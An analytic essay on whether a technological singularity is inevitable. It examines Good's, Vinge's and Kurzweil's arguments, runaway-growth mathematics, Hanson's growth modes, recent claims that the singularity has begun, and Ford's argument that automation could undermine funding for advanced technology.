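# Is the technological singularity inevitable? Ford's and Bostrom's arguments and the conditions for it

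## What a singularity is and what "inevitable" could mean

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period of technological change so fast that human affairs as we know them could not continue. In most versions of the idea, the main cause is machine intelligence. Engineers build a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, including engineering. If AI then keeps improving AI, with each round making the next one faster, the result is an intelligence explosion. Some futurists also make the inevitability claim, which is that a singularity will happen whatever people choose and whatever obstacles arise.

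In 2009, two writers gave reasons to doubt that a singularity is inevitable. Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, argued that automation could take away the incomes of the consumers whose spending pays for more advanced technology. In his view, a singularity is possible but depends on an economy that can keep funding the research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, argued that the outcome depends on whether development efforts continue and on how quickly further improvements get harder. He considered a singularity realistic under some assumptions, but denied that a feedback loop is enough to guarantee one.

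### Four versions of the idea

The first known mention of a "singularity" in technological progress is in *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". He spent only one sentence on the idea, gave no date, did not mention thinking machines, and did not make clear which of the two men had put it that way. In the sentence just before, von Neumann worries that civilisation may come to care less about abstract science, and that "the present curiosities in science may cease". Such a loss of interest is one reason a singularity might not come about.

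The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for the singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. A machine that designs better than people do will probably produce a better successor, but Good's definition does not establish how much better the successor will be or how long it will take to build, and an explosion depends on both. Good was more guarded about whether anyone would build the first ultraintelligent machine. He thought it "more probable than not" that this would happen within the twentieth century, but it did not.

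Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, adopted Good's idea of a runaway and asked what anyone could know about what comes after it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, had noticed that his fellow novelists could no longer extrapolate far before reaching something unknowable. In a magazine piece ten years earlier, quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, he had compared the transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. In 1993 he called it a point "where our models must be discarded". He saw four ways to get there: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Extrapolating mainly from steady progress in computer hardware, he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived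 before 2005 or after 2030.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, also uses the word "singularity", but for a slower transition than Vinge's. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he describes a future period of change so rapid and deep that human life "will be irreversibly transformed", and he puts it at around 2045. He arrives at this forecast by extending exponential trends in computing and other fields, an argument he calls the law of accelerating returns. Bostrom observes that Kurzweil's scenario is more gradual than Vinge's. In it, technology in general keeps accelerating, without a near-overnight transformation by self-improving AI.

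### Exponential growth and runaway growth

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every two years reaches 32 after ten years, 1,024 after twenty and a little over a million after forty, but it is finite at every date. The curve also has no special moment, because the quantity grows by about 41 per cent every year. The sharp bend that people see in the graph moves when they redraw it on another scale. A forecaster who wants to date the singularity by extending an exponential trend therefore has to add a criterion from outside the trend, usually a threshold. Transpolitica describes a common one, the year (around 2045) when a computer costing $1,000 would match all human brains combined.

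If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before, the first might take two years, the next one year, and the next six months. However many doublings follow, they all finish before the end of the fourth year, because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4. About a day and a half before the end of that year, the quantity has doubled ten times and reached 1,024, which took twenty years at the steady pace. About two minutes before the end, it passes a million. A smooth curve through these points has the formula 4/(4 − t), where t is the time in years. At t = 4 the formula divides by zero, so the curve has a singularity there in the mathematical sense.

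The two cases differ in the strength of the feedback. Under exponential growth, the amount added per year is proportional to the size of the quantity, so a quantity twice as large grows twice as fast. In the runaway case, a quantity twice as large grows four times as fast. Good's argument depends on this stronger feedback, in which each improvement also shortens the time until the next.

Each doubling must also shorten the wait for the next by enough. If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into twenty years. But if the nth doubling takes 2/n years, so that the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, two-thirds of a year, half a year and so on, the total time grows without limit even though each doubling is shorter than the last. A hundred doublings take a little over ten years, but there is no date by which infinitely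 many have happened. A list of accelerating trends therefore does not establish a runaway.

No physical quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must fail before the end of the fourth year, when the process runs short of energy or materials or reaches a limit set by the laws of physics. The runaway case therefore predicts very fast growth up to some ceiling, and much depends on how high that ceiling is. For Bostrom, the singularity hypothesis requires the rapid phase to last long enough to radically change the human condition.

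### Four claims in one word

Someone who calls the singularity inevitable may have any of these in mind:

- Superintelligence is possible.
- Superintelligence will come eventually if development continues.
- Superintelligence will come suddenly.
- Superintelligence will come soon, whatever anyone does.

People slide between them, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

Whether a singularity is possible is a question for physics, computer science and perhaps the philosophy of mind. Vinge took the doubts seriously. He cited Roger Penrose's and John Searle's arguments against machine minds, and he reported a minority view among researchers that single neurons compute far more than most people assume. If that view was right, the computers of the early 1990s were less powerful than the brain by a factor of as much as ten billion. In that case, he wrote, "we might never see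 a Singularity". Hardware progress would level off because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work behind it. The world would have some very powerful machines, but progress would end.

The claim about what will happen eventually is easier to support than any claim about dates. Bostrom compares this to predicting a traveller's progress. It may be hard to predict where she will be one hour after setting out, but easy to predict that she will have arrived after five. His technological completion conjecture is also about the eventual outcome. It holds that if development efforts do not effectively cease, technology will eventually provide every important basic capability it could provide.

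According to Bostrom, most proponents of the singularity hypothesis believe that the singularity will come both suddenly and soon, but he points out that these claims are logically distinct. Research might progress slowly for three centuries and then produce an intelligence explosion within a month, which would be sudden but not soon. In Kurzweil's scenario, the singularity arrives within decades, but fairly smoothly. Arguments about how self-improvement feeds on itself therefore bear on how sudden a singularity would be but hardly at all on when it would happen, which is easier to address with evidence such as falling computing costs, though that evidence leaves open whether the change would be abrupt.

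The remaining part, "whatever anyone does", turns a forecast into a claim of inevitability. Vinge writes that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." His step from possibility to certainty depends entirely on competition. Every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage, he argues, that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. This is a claim about how governments and firms behave, so better knowledge of computers would not settle it. Even Vinge leaves people some influence, comparing them to those who set off an avalanche and can still choose where to give the first push.

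"Inevitable" can also be taken to mean either very likely or impossible to prevent. A forecaster may be 95 per cent sure that something will happen because she expects that nobody will seriously try to prevent it, even if people could. Calling a singularity inevitable means that people would fail to prevent it if they tried, and a high probability, even one close to certainty, does not establish that.

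### Who says that it has begun

In 2025 and 2026 several prominent people in technology stopped forecasting the singularity and announced it. They did not all announce the same thing.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that the world had passed the "event horizon" and that takeoff had begun, as the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻 recalls in *奥特曼马斯克豪言*. In a podcast interview released on 25 July 2026, he said, "We're now, like, in the singularity," according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). ABC News, in its own words rather than Altman's, explained the singularity as a threshold at which AI can improve itself and set off progress that people may find difficult to control. In 华尔街见闻's summary of the interview, Altman describes progress as gradual rather than explosive and says scientists have become two to three times as productive,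 which would be a remarkable change in working life but far from what Good had in mind.

On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, Altman said that "we are on the eve of the singularity". *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) defines the term as the point where AI-driven change outruns people's ability to follow it. In July Altman had said we were already in the singularity, and the two statements are hard to reconcile unless the meaning shifted in between. On the same podcast he said of the coming wave of inventions that "the trend seems certain at this point", but also that AI laboratories will need common limits on how fast AI improves itself. The remark about limits makes sense only if people can still affect the pace.

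*Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Elon Musk said in January 2026 that "we have entered the singularity". He came closer to giving a criterion in a post on 31 July, where he wrote that AI already surpasses humans in many ways and that we are in the singularity, according to *马斯克和奥尔特曼达成共识* (2026) on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Surpassing humans in many ways is a much weaker criterion than surpassing them in "virtually all domains of interest", and it doesn't specify a growth rate.

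Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, used the term most loosely. In August 2026 they told their investors that the singularity had begun on 1 January, while admitting that the term was fuzzy. According to TechSpot's *Stripe says the "singularity" began eight months ago* (2026), they apparently meant a turning point in long-term trends, and their evidence was a surge in new firms. The surge is real enough. Kahn reports that incorporations through Stripe's own service more than doubled and that new sign-ups rose by 50 per cent in a year. He also cites an analysis of US census data by the Nasdaq Economic Institute, in which one-person firms are up 20 per cent since 2025 and the formation of larger firms is roughly flat. That pattern fits a simpler explanation, that AI tools let one person do work that used to need a few employees. The Collisons also cited the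 turning point as a reason for Stripe to remain private.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the most careful statement of the group. In a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026, published two days later in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he described the singularity as AI speeding up scientific and technical progress so drastically that humans find it hard to keep up. He said that 2026 had brought convincing evidence that it had begun, citing AI contributions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. He added that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

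This is good evidence that AI has started to accelerate research. Clark quoted Vinge in support, but Vinge held that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity" and that acceleration without it would bring only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. Clark also did not present the process as beyond anyone's control, since much of his lecture concerned how people could share the benefits if they exercised foresight and restraint.

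Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind claimed the least. Kahn reports that he told a Stanford University podcast that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", but gives no definition from him. The phrase implies that the singularity has not happened yet and leaves open whether it will.

The looser the definition, the easier it is to call the singularity inevitable. Transpolitica notes that Singularity University, a training organisation, uses the word for roughly what digital photography did to film. In that sense, singularities have happened many times and more are surely coming. If a jump in the number of new companies is enough, the singularity is already here and nobody can prevent it. But certainty about these looser meanings doesn't justify certainty about the stricter one. An investor who accepts the Collisons' date has learned something about how fast people are starting businesses,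 but still doesn't know whether each improvement in AI will shorten the wait for the next, or whether a government could stop the process if it wanted to.

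## Kurzweil's argument that accelerating trends lead there

Ray Kurzweil makes the most developed case for a singularity from past trends. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) recalled that his 1989 book had presented a future "headed inevitably toward machines greatly exceeding human intelligence". His evidence is mainly a century of falling computing costs, which he explains by his law of accelerating returns. If there is such a law, the trend will continue for the same reason it has lasted so far, and nobody in particular has to keep it going.

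### How the law is supposed to work

Kurzweil begins with how a single method, which he calls a paradigm, develops. Shrinking the transistors on a flat chip is one example. A paradigm improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as engineers use up its potential, forming an S-curve. As it levels off, money moves into alternatives, one of which usually serves some small market already. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further. By about 1960 transistors were already used in portable radios and could replace the tubes. Each new S-curve climbs higher than the last, and over a long period the chain of curves looks like a single exponential.

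Kurzweil argues that two kinds of feedback speed up the chain. First, engineers get better tools. They designed the first computers on paper, but by 2005 they used workstations that worked out many details of the next generation. Good's feedback loop, with machines doing all the designing, would be the last stage of this process. Second, companies spend more on improving computing as it becomes more useful for its price. Kurzweil concludes that the doubling time itself gets shorter, which he calls a second level of exponential growth.

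Kurzweil plotted 49 machines from the twentieth century by the computing speed that $1,000 bought. They span five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. By his reading, computing per dollar took three years to double at the start of the century, two years in the middle and about one year by 2005. He expected integrated circuits to reach their limits before 2020 and three-dimensional molecular computing to replace them.

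Some observers call the smooth chip trend a self-fulfilling prophecy, since the industry publishes a road map and then works to it. Kurzweil answers that other technologies have followed similar curves without sharing the chip makers' methods. Different engineers at different companies improved disk drives, and the cost of reading DNA fell from about ten dollars per base pair in 1990 to a couple of cents in 2004. These examples are a good answer to the charge that he has generalised from one industry's habits, but they are weaker evidence that a new paradigm always succeeds the old one. Passenger transport moved from horses to trains to propeller aircraft to jets, but ordinary airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s, and airlines could not run the faster Concorde profitably.

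### The arithmetic behind 2045

Kurzweil estimates that a computer could do the work of a human brain with 10¹⁶ calculations per second (a 1 followed by 16 zeros). A hundred trillion connections, each performing 200 calculations per second, would give roughly that total. Matching ten billion brains would then take 10²⁶ calculations per second.

Kurzweil projects that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. The computers produced in a year would then perform 10²⁶ calculations per second, as many as all living human brains. He does not count this as the singularity, because it does not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 alone to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. A year's production would then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, so he sets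 the date of the singularity at 2045.

Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes thirty doublings. To fit them between the early 2030s and 2045, computing per dollar would have to double about every five months. At one doubling a year, it would reach 10²⁶ in the early 2060s. The 2045 date therefore requires a strong second level of exponential growth. Kurzweil's steps are also oddly uneven. He expected $1,000 to buy one brain's worth of computing, 10¹⁶, by around 2020, which leaves a tenfold gain for the next decade or so and a billionfold gain for the one after. He says specialised chips and borrowed computing might raise the figure for the early 2030s to 10²⁰, but computing per dollar would still have to double about every eight months.

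*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, in which AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the calculation, questions why the threshold should be a billion times all human brains. The number might be an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should already have happened, but Kurzweil does not explain why the level reached in the early 2030s would be too low. Software is the other large gap in his argument. He agrees that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient", and in 2005 he expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, since brain scans were getting sharper every year. As AI Impacts points out, he never compares that progress with the hardware schedule, so it is unclear whether the software would be ready in time.

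In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps his forecasts that the singularity will come in 2045 and that a machine will pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029. (In the test, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which.) He now describes the singularity as people connecting their brains to computers and extending their minds "many millions-fold". He reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, and he considers the world on schedule. But he has kept the 2045 date even though he now gives the doubling time as about sixteen months, roughly a third longer than the year or so he gave in 2005.

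### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson found a different pattern in a much longer record. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he tried to describe estimates of world output over two million years with as few exponentials as possible. He based the early figures on population estimates, because most people lived near subsistence until recently and twice as many people meant roughly twice the output. His preferred model has three growth modes. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among foragers and every 909 years among farmers, and it doubles every 6.3 years under industry. The world economy was doubling only about every fifteen years when he wrote because, in the model, the slow transition from farming to industry was still under way.

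Farming economies grew about 250 times as fast as foraging ones, and industrial economies about 140 times as fast as farming ones. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. At that pace, the economy would double 26 times in a year, becoming 67 million times larger. Bostrom (2014) argues in *Superintelligence* that people in earlier eras might have found present growth just as absurd. In early prehistory, humanity took about a million years to add enough productive capacity to keep another million people alive at subsistence level. The world economy now adds that much every ninety minutes.

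Two jumps are very few to generalise from. Hanson gets a third by counting the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years, but brain size is not economic output. His other model, a plain sum of four exponentials, fits the same data almost as well (an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7) and puts the next doubling time anywhere from about eighteen days to four years. When he tested his preferred model with data only up to 1900, it estimated the industrial doubling time almost exactly but dated the changeover to about 2060 instead of 2020, so he trusts its growth rates more than its timing. All of this assumes that a faster mode is possible. In the abstract of one version of the paper, Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, and Bostrom places little weight on it in his own case for machine superintelligence.

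Hanson's account also conflicts with Kurzweil's. In Hanson's account, growth is steady within each growth mode, so someone who studied only the farming era would see no acceleration and get little warning of the industrial era. Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* describes both readings of history, continuous acceleration and occasional new modes. The second better fits the record since 1900, because growth has been roughly constant, as Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* notes.

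Extrapolating continuous acceleration has a poor record as a forecasting method. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population with the kind of curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, in this case 13 November 2026. Within about a decade, the growth rate of world population began to fall. When Hanson fitted the same kind of curve to world output, it reached infinity in 2004.

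### Whether the acceleration is real

Bostrom objects mainly that Kurzweil's charts show a "hand-picked portfolio of hot technologies". He suggests economic growth as a fairer index because it weights every improvement in productivity by its economic importance. By his figure, the world economy doubles about every twenty years. Over forty years it quadruples, while a technology that doubles every year improves a trillionfold.

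Kurzweil answers that information technology is absorbing the rest of the economy. Its share of gross domestic product rose from 4.2 per cent in 1977 to 8.2 per cent in 1998, and he expects it to eventually include nearly all economic activity. Hanson cautions that many processes inside an economy grow much faster than the whole, but almost always slow down once the size of the economy starts to limit them. Very rarely, one of them changes the economy so much that everything else speeds up to match. Computing may be one of these rare cases, but chip prices cannot show whether it is.

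Bostrom also doubts that progress used to be as slow as the law implies. He cites the historian of technology Vaclav Smil, who considers the 1880s the most innovative decade in history. Kurzweil holds that the rate of major innovation is now doubling every ten years. If it had doubled that often since the 1880s, the first decade of this century would have been about 4,000 times as innovative. Kurzweil gives the ten-year figure only for the present, but even doubling every thirty years would have made that decade sixteen times as innovative. Smil's ranking is one historian's judgement, and innovativeness is hard to measure, but a sixteenfold difference should still be noticeable.

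Kurzweil plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer to show that acceleration goes back much further than computers. One axis shows how long ago each event happened and the other shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales, where each step multiplies by ten. The points fall close to a straight line that runs down towards the present. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine who had praised the book, objected in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) that such a chart points to "now" whenever someone draws it. If a chronicler remembers one great event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10, the gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, and the points form a perfect straight line. A chronicler in 1700 who remembered events in the same pattern would have drawn the same line, pointing to 1700.

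Kurzweil replies that the line does not depend on his own choice of events. He combined fifteen lists from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend with some scatter. This shows that he did not pick events to suit his theory, but it does not answer Kelly, because the people who made the lists also lived in the present, and knew and cared more about recent events. Combining their lists averages out their disagreements but does not remove any bias they share.

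The physicist Theodore Modis reduced the lists to 28 milestones, and Kurzweil reproduces the result as further support. But in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis tried both an exponential and an S-curve on the data and preferred the S-curve, which puts the fastest change at about the present and a slowdown ahead. He later argued in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that Kurzweil was mistaking the early part of an S-curve for an exponential.

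Early growth toward a ceiling is easily mistaken for exponential growth. If one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every two years, and another starts out the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000, they stand at 32 and 31 after ten years. They reach 1,024 and 506 after twenty years, and 32,768 and 970 after thirty. With ordinary measurement errors, no one could tell them apart during the first decade. The same difficulty affects Modis, though, because it is very hard to estimate the ceiling from data collected before the bend. Kurzweil would add that he expects every paradigm to level off. His claim is about the succession of paradigms, so the disagreement is over whether another one will follow.

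### How the trends have run since 2005

Bostrom's simplest objection was that exponential trends might not last another four decades. Nearly half of that time has passed, and computing is still getting cheaper at an exponential rate. Kurzweil's 2024 book estimates the pace with three comparisons of what a dollar buys, each giving an average doubling time. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo and Fleming (2026) measured progress in the chips that do much of the world's AI work. Performance doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit arithmetic, the less precise kind common in AI, and every 1.67 years for 32-bit arithmetic. But launch prices also doubled about every five years, so performance per dollar grew more slowly.

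| What the figure covers | Doubling time of computing per dollar |
|---|---|
| 1959 to 2023, from Kurzweil's 2024 figures | about 19 months |
| 1969 to 2016, from the same | about 18 months |
| 2005 to 2023, from the same | about 16 months |
| NVIDIA datacentre chips, 16-bit, from Del Sozzo and Fleming | about 24 months |
| NVIDIA datacentre chips, 32-bit, from the same | about 30 months |
| Needed from the early 2030s for Kurzweil's 2045 | about 5 months |

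Kurzweil's numbers and NVIDIA's are not strictly comparable, because his use the best value available at each date, while NVIDIA's use its launch prices. Neither set has a doubling time close to a year, let alone five months, and Kurzweil's own figures show at most a slight acceleration over six decades. Growth has therefore stayed exponential, but there is little sign of the second level of exponential growth on which the 2045 date depends. The memory attached to these chips has improved even more slowly. Del Sozzo and Fleming found that its size and bandwidth took more than three years to double.

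The absolute level of computing per dollar is also behind Kurzweil's schedule. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from NVIDIA's H100 chip, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and cost around $40,000 in 2023. That is 2.5 × 10¹³ operations per second for $1,000, or one four-hundredth of what Kurzweil expected by about 2020. If computing per dollar doubles every two years from there, $1,000 will buy the computing power he estimated for one brain in about 2040. The level he predicted for the mid-2040s would arrive after 2100, or around 2080 at his own doubling time of sixteen months.

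The hardware that Kurzweil's 2045 calculation needs might never arrive. *GATE* assumes a ceiling on hardware, based on how many operations a joule of energy can support and how many joules a dollar can buy. The ceiling is about 100,000 times the H100's value for money, and Kurzweil's figure is tens of millions of times higher than that. He hopes to avoid the energy limit with reversible computers, which can undo their intermediate steps and so give off very little heat. The modellers acknowledge that their ceiling is very uncertain and that hardware might reach some other limit first. Wherever the limit lies, the 2045 calculation relies on a kind of hardware very unlike today's chips.

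Kurzweil's forecasts about AI have done better than his forecasts about hardware. In a 2018 survey he cites, experts put human-level machine intelligence at around 2060. By May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved to his date of 2029, and it later moved as early as 2026. His Turing test forecast still has three years to come true, but few people would now call it extreme.

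Kurzweil was right that cheap computing would make the difference, but he had described engineers copying the brain region by region from scans. Instead, they trained large neural networks on data, an old idea that became practical in the 2010s, after computing per dollar had risen, by his count, 2.8 billion times since 1969. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Bostrom reports, had argued that software development was running into a complexity barrier. That was a fair description of programs built from hand-written rules, where each new rule can clash with all the others. Neural networks avoid this problem because they learn from examples, so nobody has to write the rules.

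Better methods have since made AI cheaper much faster than better chips have. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cost of reaching a given score on standard tests. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, a ten-cent model did about as well as a one-dollar model had three months earlier. Hardware prices barely change in three months, so almost all of that gain must have come from the models. This supports Kurzweil's general outlook but undermines his arithmetic. If methods can improve that quickly, the number of calculations in a human brain is a poor guide to when machines will overtake people, which may happen well before his hardware targets are met.

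Even a trend that holds for a century need not be a law. A law would also cover what happens when conditions change, for instance if the money ran out or governments restricted the research, and a chart of past prices contains no such cases. Lanier objects to the idea of technology as a process with its own momentum. In his view, people create technology and could do it differently. Kurzweil grants that every point on his curves represents "an intense human drama of innovation and competition", but he takes the smoothness of the curves as a sign that the outcome does not depend on the actors. That doesn't follow, because many people who face similar incentives will produce a smooth total for as long as the incentives last. The number of weddings in a large country, for example, is fairly predictable from year to year, even though couples choose whether to marry.

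For chips, the incentive was a growing market. Kurzweil reports that the price of a bit of computer memory halved every year and a half, while the number of bits that manufacturers shipped doubled every 1.1 years. Because purchases grew faster than prices fell, the semiconductor industry's revenue grew by 18 per cent a year from 1958 to 2002. Had purchases doubled only every year and a half, revenue from memory would not have grown. The price curve that Kurzweil extends to 2045 therefore depended in part on customers who could afford to buy more every year. Open Philanthropy notes that keeping up with Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) is getting more expensive, though it adds that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation.

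## Ford's argument that automation could cut off its own funding

The customers who paid for decades of better computers mostly got their money from jobs. In *The Lights in the Tunnel*, Martin Ford (2009) argues that if computers took those jobs, the market for new technology could shrink before anyone had paid for the most ambitious technologies. Most of the book is about unemployment. Ford discusses the singularity in a few pages of the second chapter and in two pages of the appendix, under the heading "The Technology Paradox".

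### The tunnel

Ford represents the world's mass market as a dark tunnel filled with moving white lights. Each light is a person who buys things in that market, and its brightness is that person's purchasing power. The tunnel holds about a billion lights, most of medium brightness and a few very bright. Outside it are five billion faint lights, which represent people too poor to take part. Screens on the tunnel walls advertise companies' products. When someone buys a car, their light touches the carmaker's screen and dims a little, and the screen brightens. Almost at once, the carmaker's employees brighten too, because the company pays them. The light keeps circulating this way, and the total slowly grows.

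Ford then assumes that machines replace perhaps 40 or 50 per cent of the average workers, who never find other work. At first the tunnel looks much the same, except that the brightest lights, the owners, get brighter because they keep the wages they no longer pay. The first firms to automate do well because their former workers are a negligible share of their customers. Once nearly every firm has automated, all of them are short of buyers. They can't return the machines, so they save money by dismissing more people, including some they had thought essential. Sales fall further, firms go out of business, and eventually even the owners lose most of their wealth.

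No single firm can escape this by keeping its workers, because it would have higher costs than its rivals and its workers would spend almost none of their wages on its products. Ford therefore expects firms to keep automating, since each has a good reason to do so even if automation ruins them all.

Most economists reject the assumption that displaced workers never find other work. They call the fear of lasting mass unemployment the Luddite fallacy, after the machine-breaking movement of 1811. They argue that machines lower prices, people buy more, and firms hire again to meet the demand. Ford replies that this has worked because machines were tools that the average worker could learn to operate. If machines become workers themselves, he argues, firms will meet extra demand by installing more machines. He is right that past recoveries don't prove that displaced workers will find new jobs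 in the future. But he assumes permanent job loss in his tunnel thought experiment and projects it in the rest of the book, and he acknowledges that he has no data for it.

Ford offers the slave economy of the American South as a historical parallel. A few planters held most of the wealth there, and visitors from the North described deserted roads and dilapidated houses. Yet the system lasted for more than two hundred years. Ford says it lasted because planters sold their cotton to Europe and the North, whereas the world as a whole has no outside customers. The parallel gives his argument little support, because selling cotton abroad let the planters buy goods made elsewhere but didn't turn the people around them into customers, and the planters still stayed rich for generations. The case suggests that extreme inequality makes an economy poor and backward, which is a much weaker claim than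 Ford's that the economy would spiral downward.

### From lost jobs to a stalled singularity

The technology paradox applies the tunnel to the futurists' hopes. Ford compares it to a time traveller who prevents his own parents from meeting. The argument runs as follows:

1. Machines that can do most routine jobs need less advanced technology than truly intelligent machines or the other inventions people associate with a singularity, so they will come first.
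2. They will permanently take away many people's wages and frighten those who still have jobs into spending less.
3. Consumer demand will therefore fall, unless people receive an income in some other way.
4. The more advanced technologies will need trillions of dollars of investment.
5. In a market economy, investors will provide that money only if they expect people to buy the results.
6. Technology could therefore slow down or halt before a singularity, unless the economy is reformed.

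Ford concludes only that this could happen. If demand collapses and nothing replaces it, he writes, "technology could essentially kill itself off". He thinks a singularity may first need "a paradigm shift in the way our economy works".

Ford's argument assumes that machines will take over most ordinary jobs before superintelligence arrives, because work such as stocking shelves requires less advanced machines. This assumption is weaker than it looks, since Good's feedback loop needs machines to take over only one occupation, the design of better machines. Ford himself expected software to reach office and knowledge workers early, because it costs less up front than mechanical equipment. If software took over AI research before it took over most other work, an intelligence explosion could begin while nearly everyone still had a wage.

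Falling demand might also take years to cut off funding, because firms must first adopt the machines, people lose their jobs, sales drop, and investors lose confidence. An intelligence explosion lasting a month would be over before investors reacted. The paradox is a more serious problem for Kurzweil's scenario, in which growing sales pay for steadily better computers over several decades.

Ford's own list of signs to watch for also complicates his argument. He predicts that weak consumer spending will push investment towards labour-saving technology, including robotics and AI. A firm with falling sales and a large wage bill has a strong reason to buy such technology. So for some time, other companies could be the customers for AI, and its funding could grow while shops lost trade. This demand would disappear once companies had few wages left to save, but by then AI could do most of the work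 that people now do.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred workers each earn $50,000 a year and spend 95 per cent of it. Together they earn $5 million and spend $4.75 million. Machines then replace forty of them, who lose $2 million in wages, of which they used to spend $1.9 million. The $2 million goes to the owners, who spend 40 per cent of it, or $800,000. Consumption falls by $1.1 million, unless investment or transfers fill the gap.

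| What happens | Consumption per year |
|---|---|
| All hundred workers have jobs | $4.75 million |
| Machines replace forty, and owners keep the wages | $3.65 million |
| The same, and the other sixty cut their spending from 95 to 85 per cent out of fear | $3.35 million |
| Owners keep half of the $2 million, and the forty receive the other half | $4.20 million |
| The forty receive all of it | $4.75 million |

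When the machines first arrive, total income is still $5 million, but people now save $1.35 million of it instead of $250,000. If the owners spend the extra $1.1 million of savings on new machines and buildings, or lend it to someone who does, total spending stays the same. If they let it sit idle, as in Ford's spiral, firms are left with unsold goods, cut production and dismiss more people, and incomes fall as well.

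In this example, demand falls because money moves from people who spend nearly all of their income to people who spend much less of it. If the owners spent 95 per cent of their new income, consumption would not fall at all, even though, as Ford often says, a machine does not go out and consume. Shops would sell as much as before, though not the same things, and forty people would still be destitute.

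Ford acknowledges that in reality some of the saved wages would reach customers as lower prices. That would help the sixty workers who still have jobs, but it would help the forty who lost theirs only if they had money from another source. He also doesn't think cheap goods would be enough, because manufactured products are a fairly small part of what most people spend, and housing and health care matter more. "You could make shopping at Wal-Mart free," Ford wrote, and many low-paid workers would still struggle with those costs.

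### The exchange with Hanson

Robin Hanson, whose growth modes pointed to another great acceleration, had already described a far more optimistic version of the same future. His 1998 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* used standard economic theory to examine what happens when machines can replace human workers completely. He concluded that growth could become ten or more times faster, even though wages might fall below what a person needs to live. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he explained that he expected a singularity to follow from human-level machine intelligence. The wealth of property and business owners would grow about as fast as the economy, so even a small holding would support its owner comfortably.

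Ford (2009), in *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines*, found this hard to believe. Workers are consumers, so if most wages collapse, consumption must collapse too. Investment could not make up the difference, because firms invest to sell to consumers later. Ford, a business owner, could think of no other good reason to invest. He also doubted that shares would make everyone rich. A share is worth what investors expect the company to earn, and a company without customers earns little. Share prices would soar only if investors expected people to spend their gains from those same soaring prices, which Ford called circular.

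Hanson answered on his blog that Ford's theory of the mass market was "nothing like standard economic theory". He argued that high inequality might be unjust and politically dangerous but did not threaten collapse, because producers could make what the rich wanted, and innovation was "just as feasible for elite products as for mass products". He also thought that Ford had confused the value of assets with the income they produce. If workers receive a smaller fraction of output, machine owners receive a larger one, whatever happens to share prices. Hanson suggested that it was simpler to imagine firms renting machines and paying for what the machines add to output.

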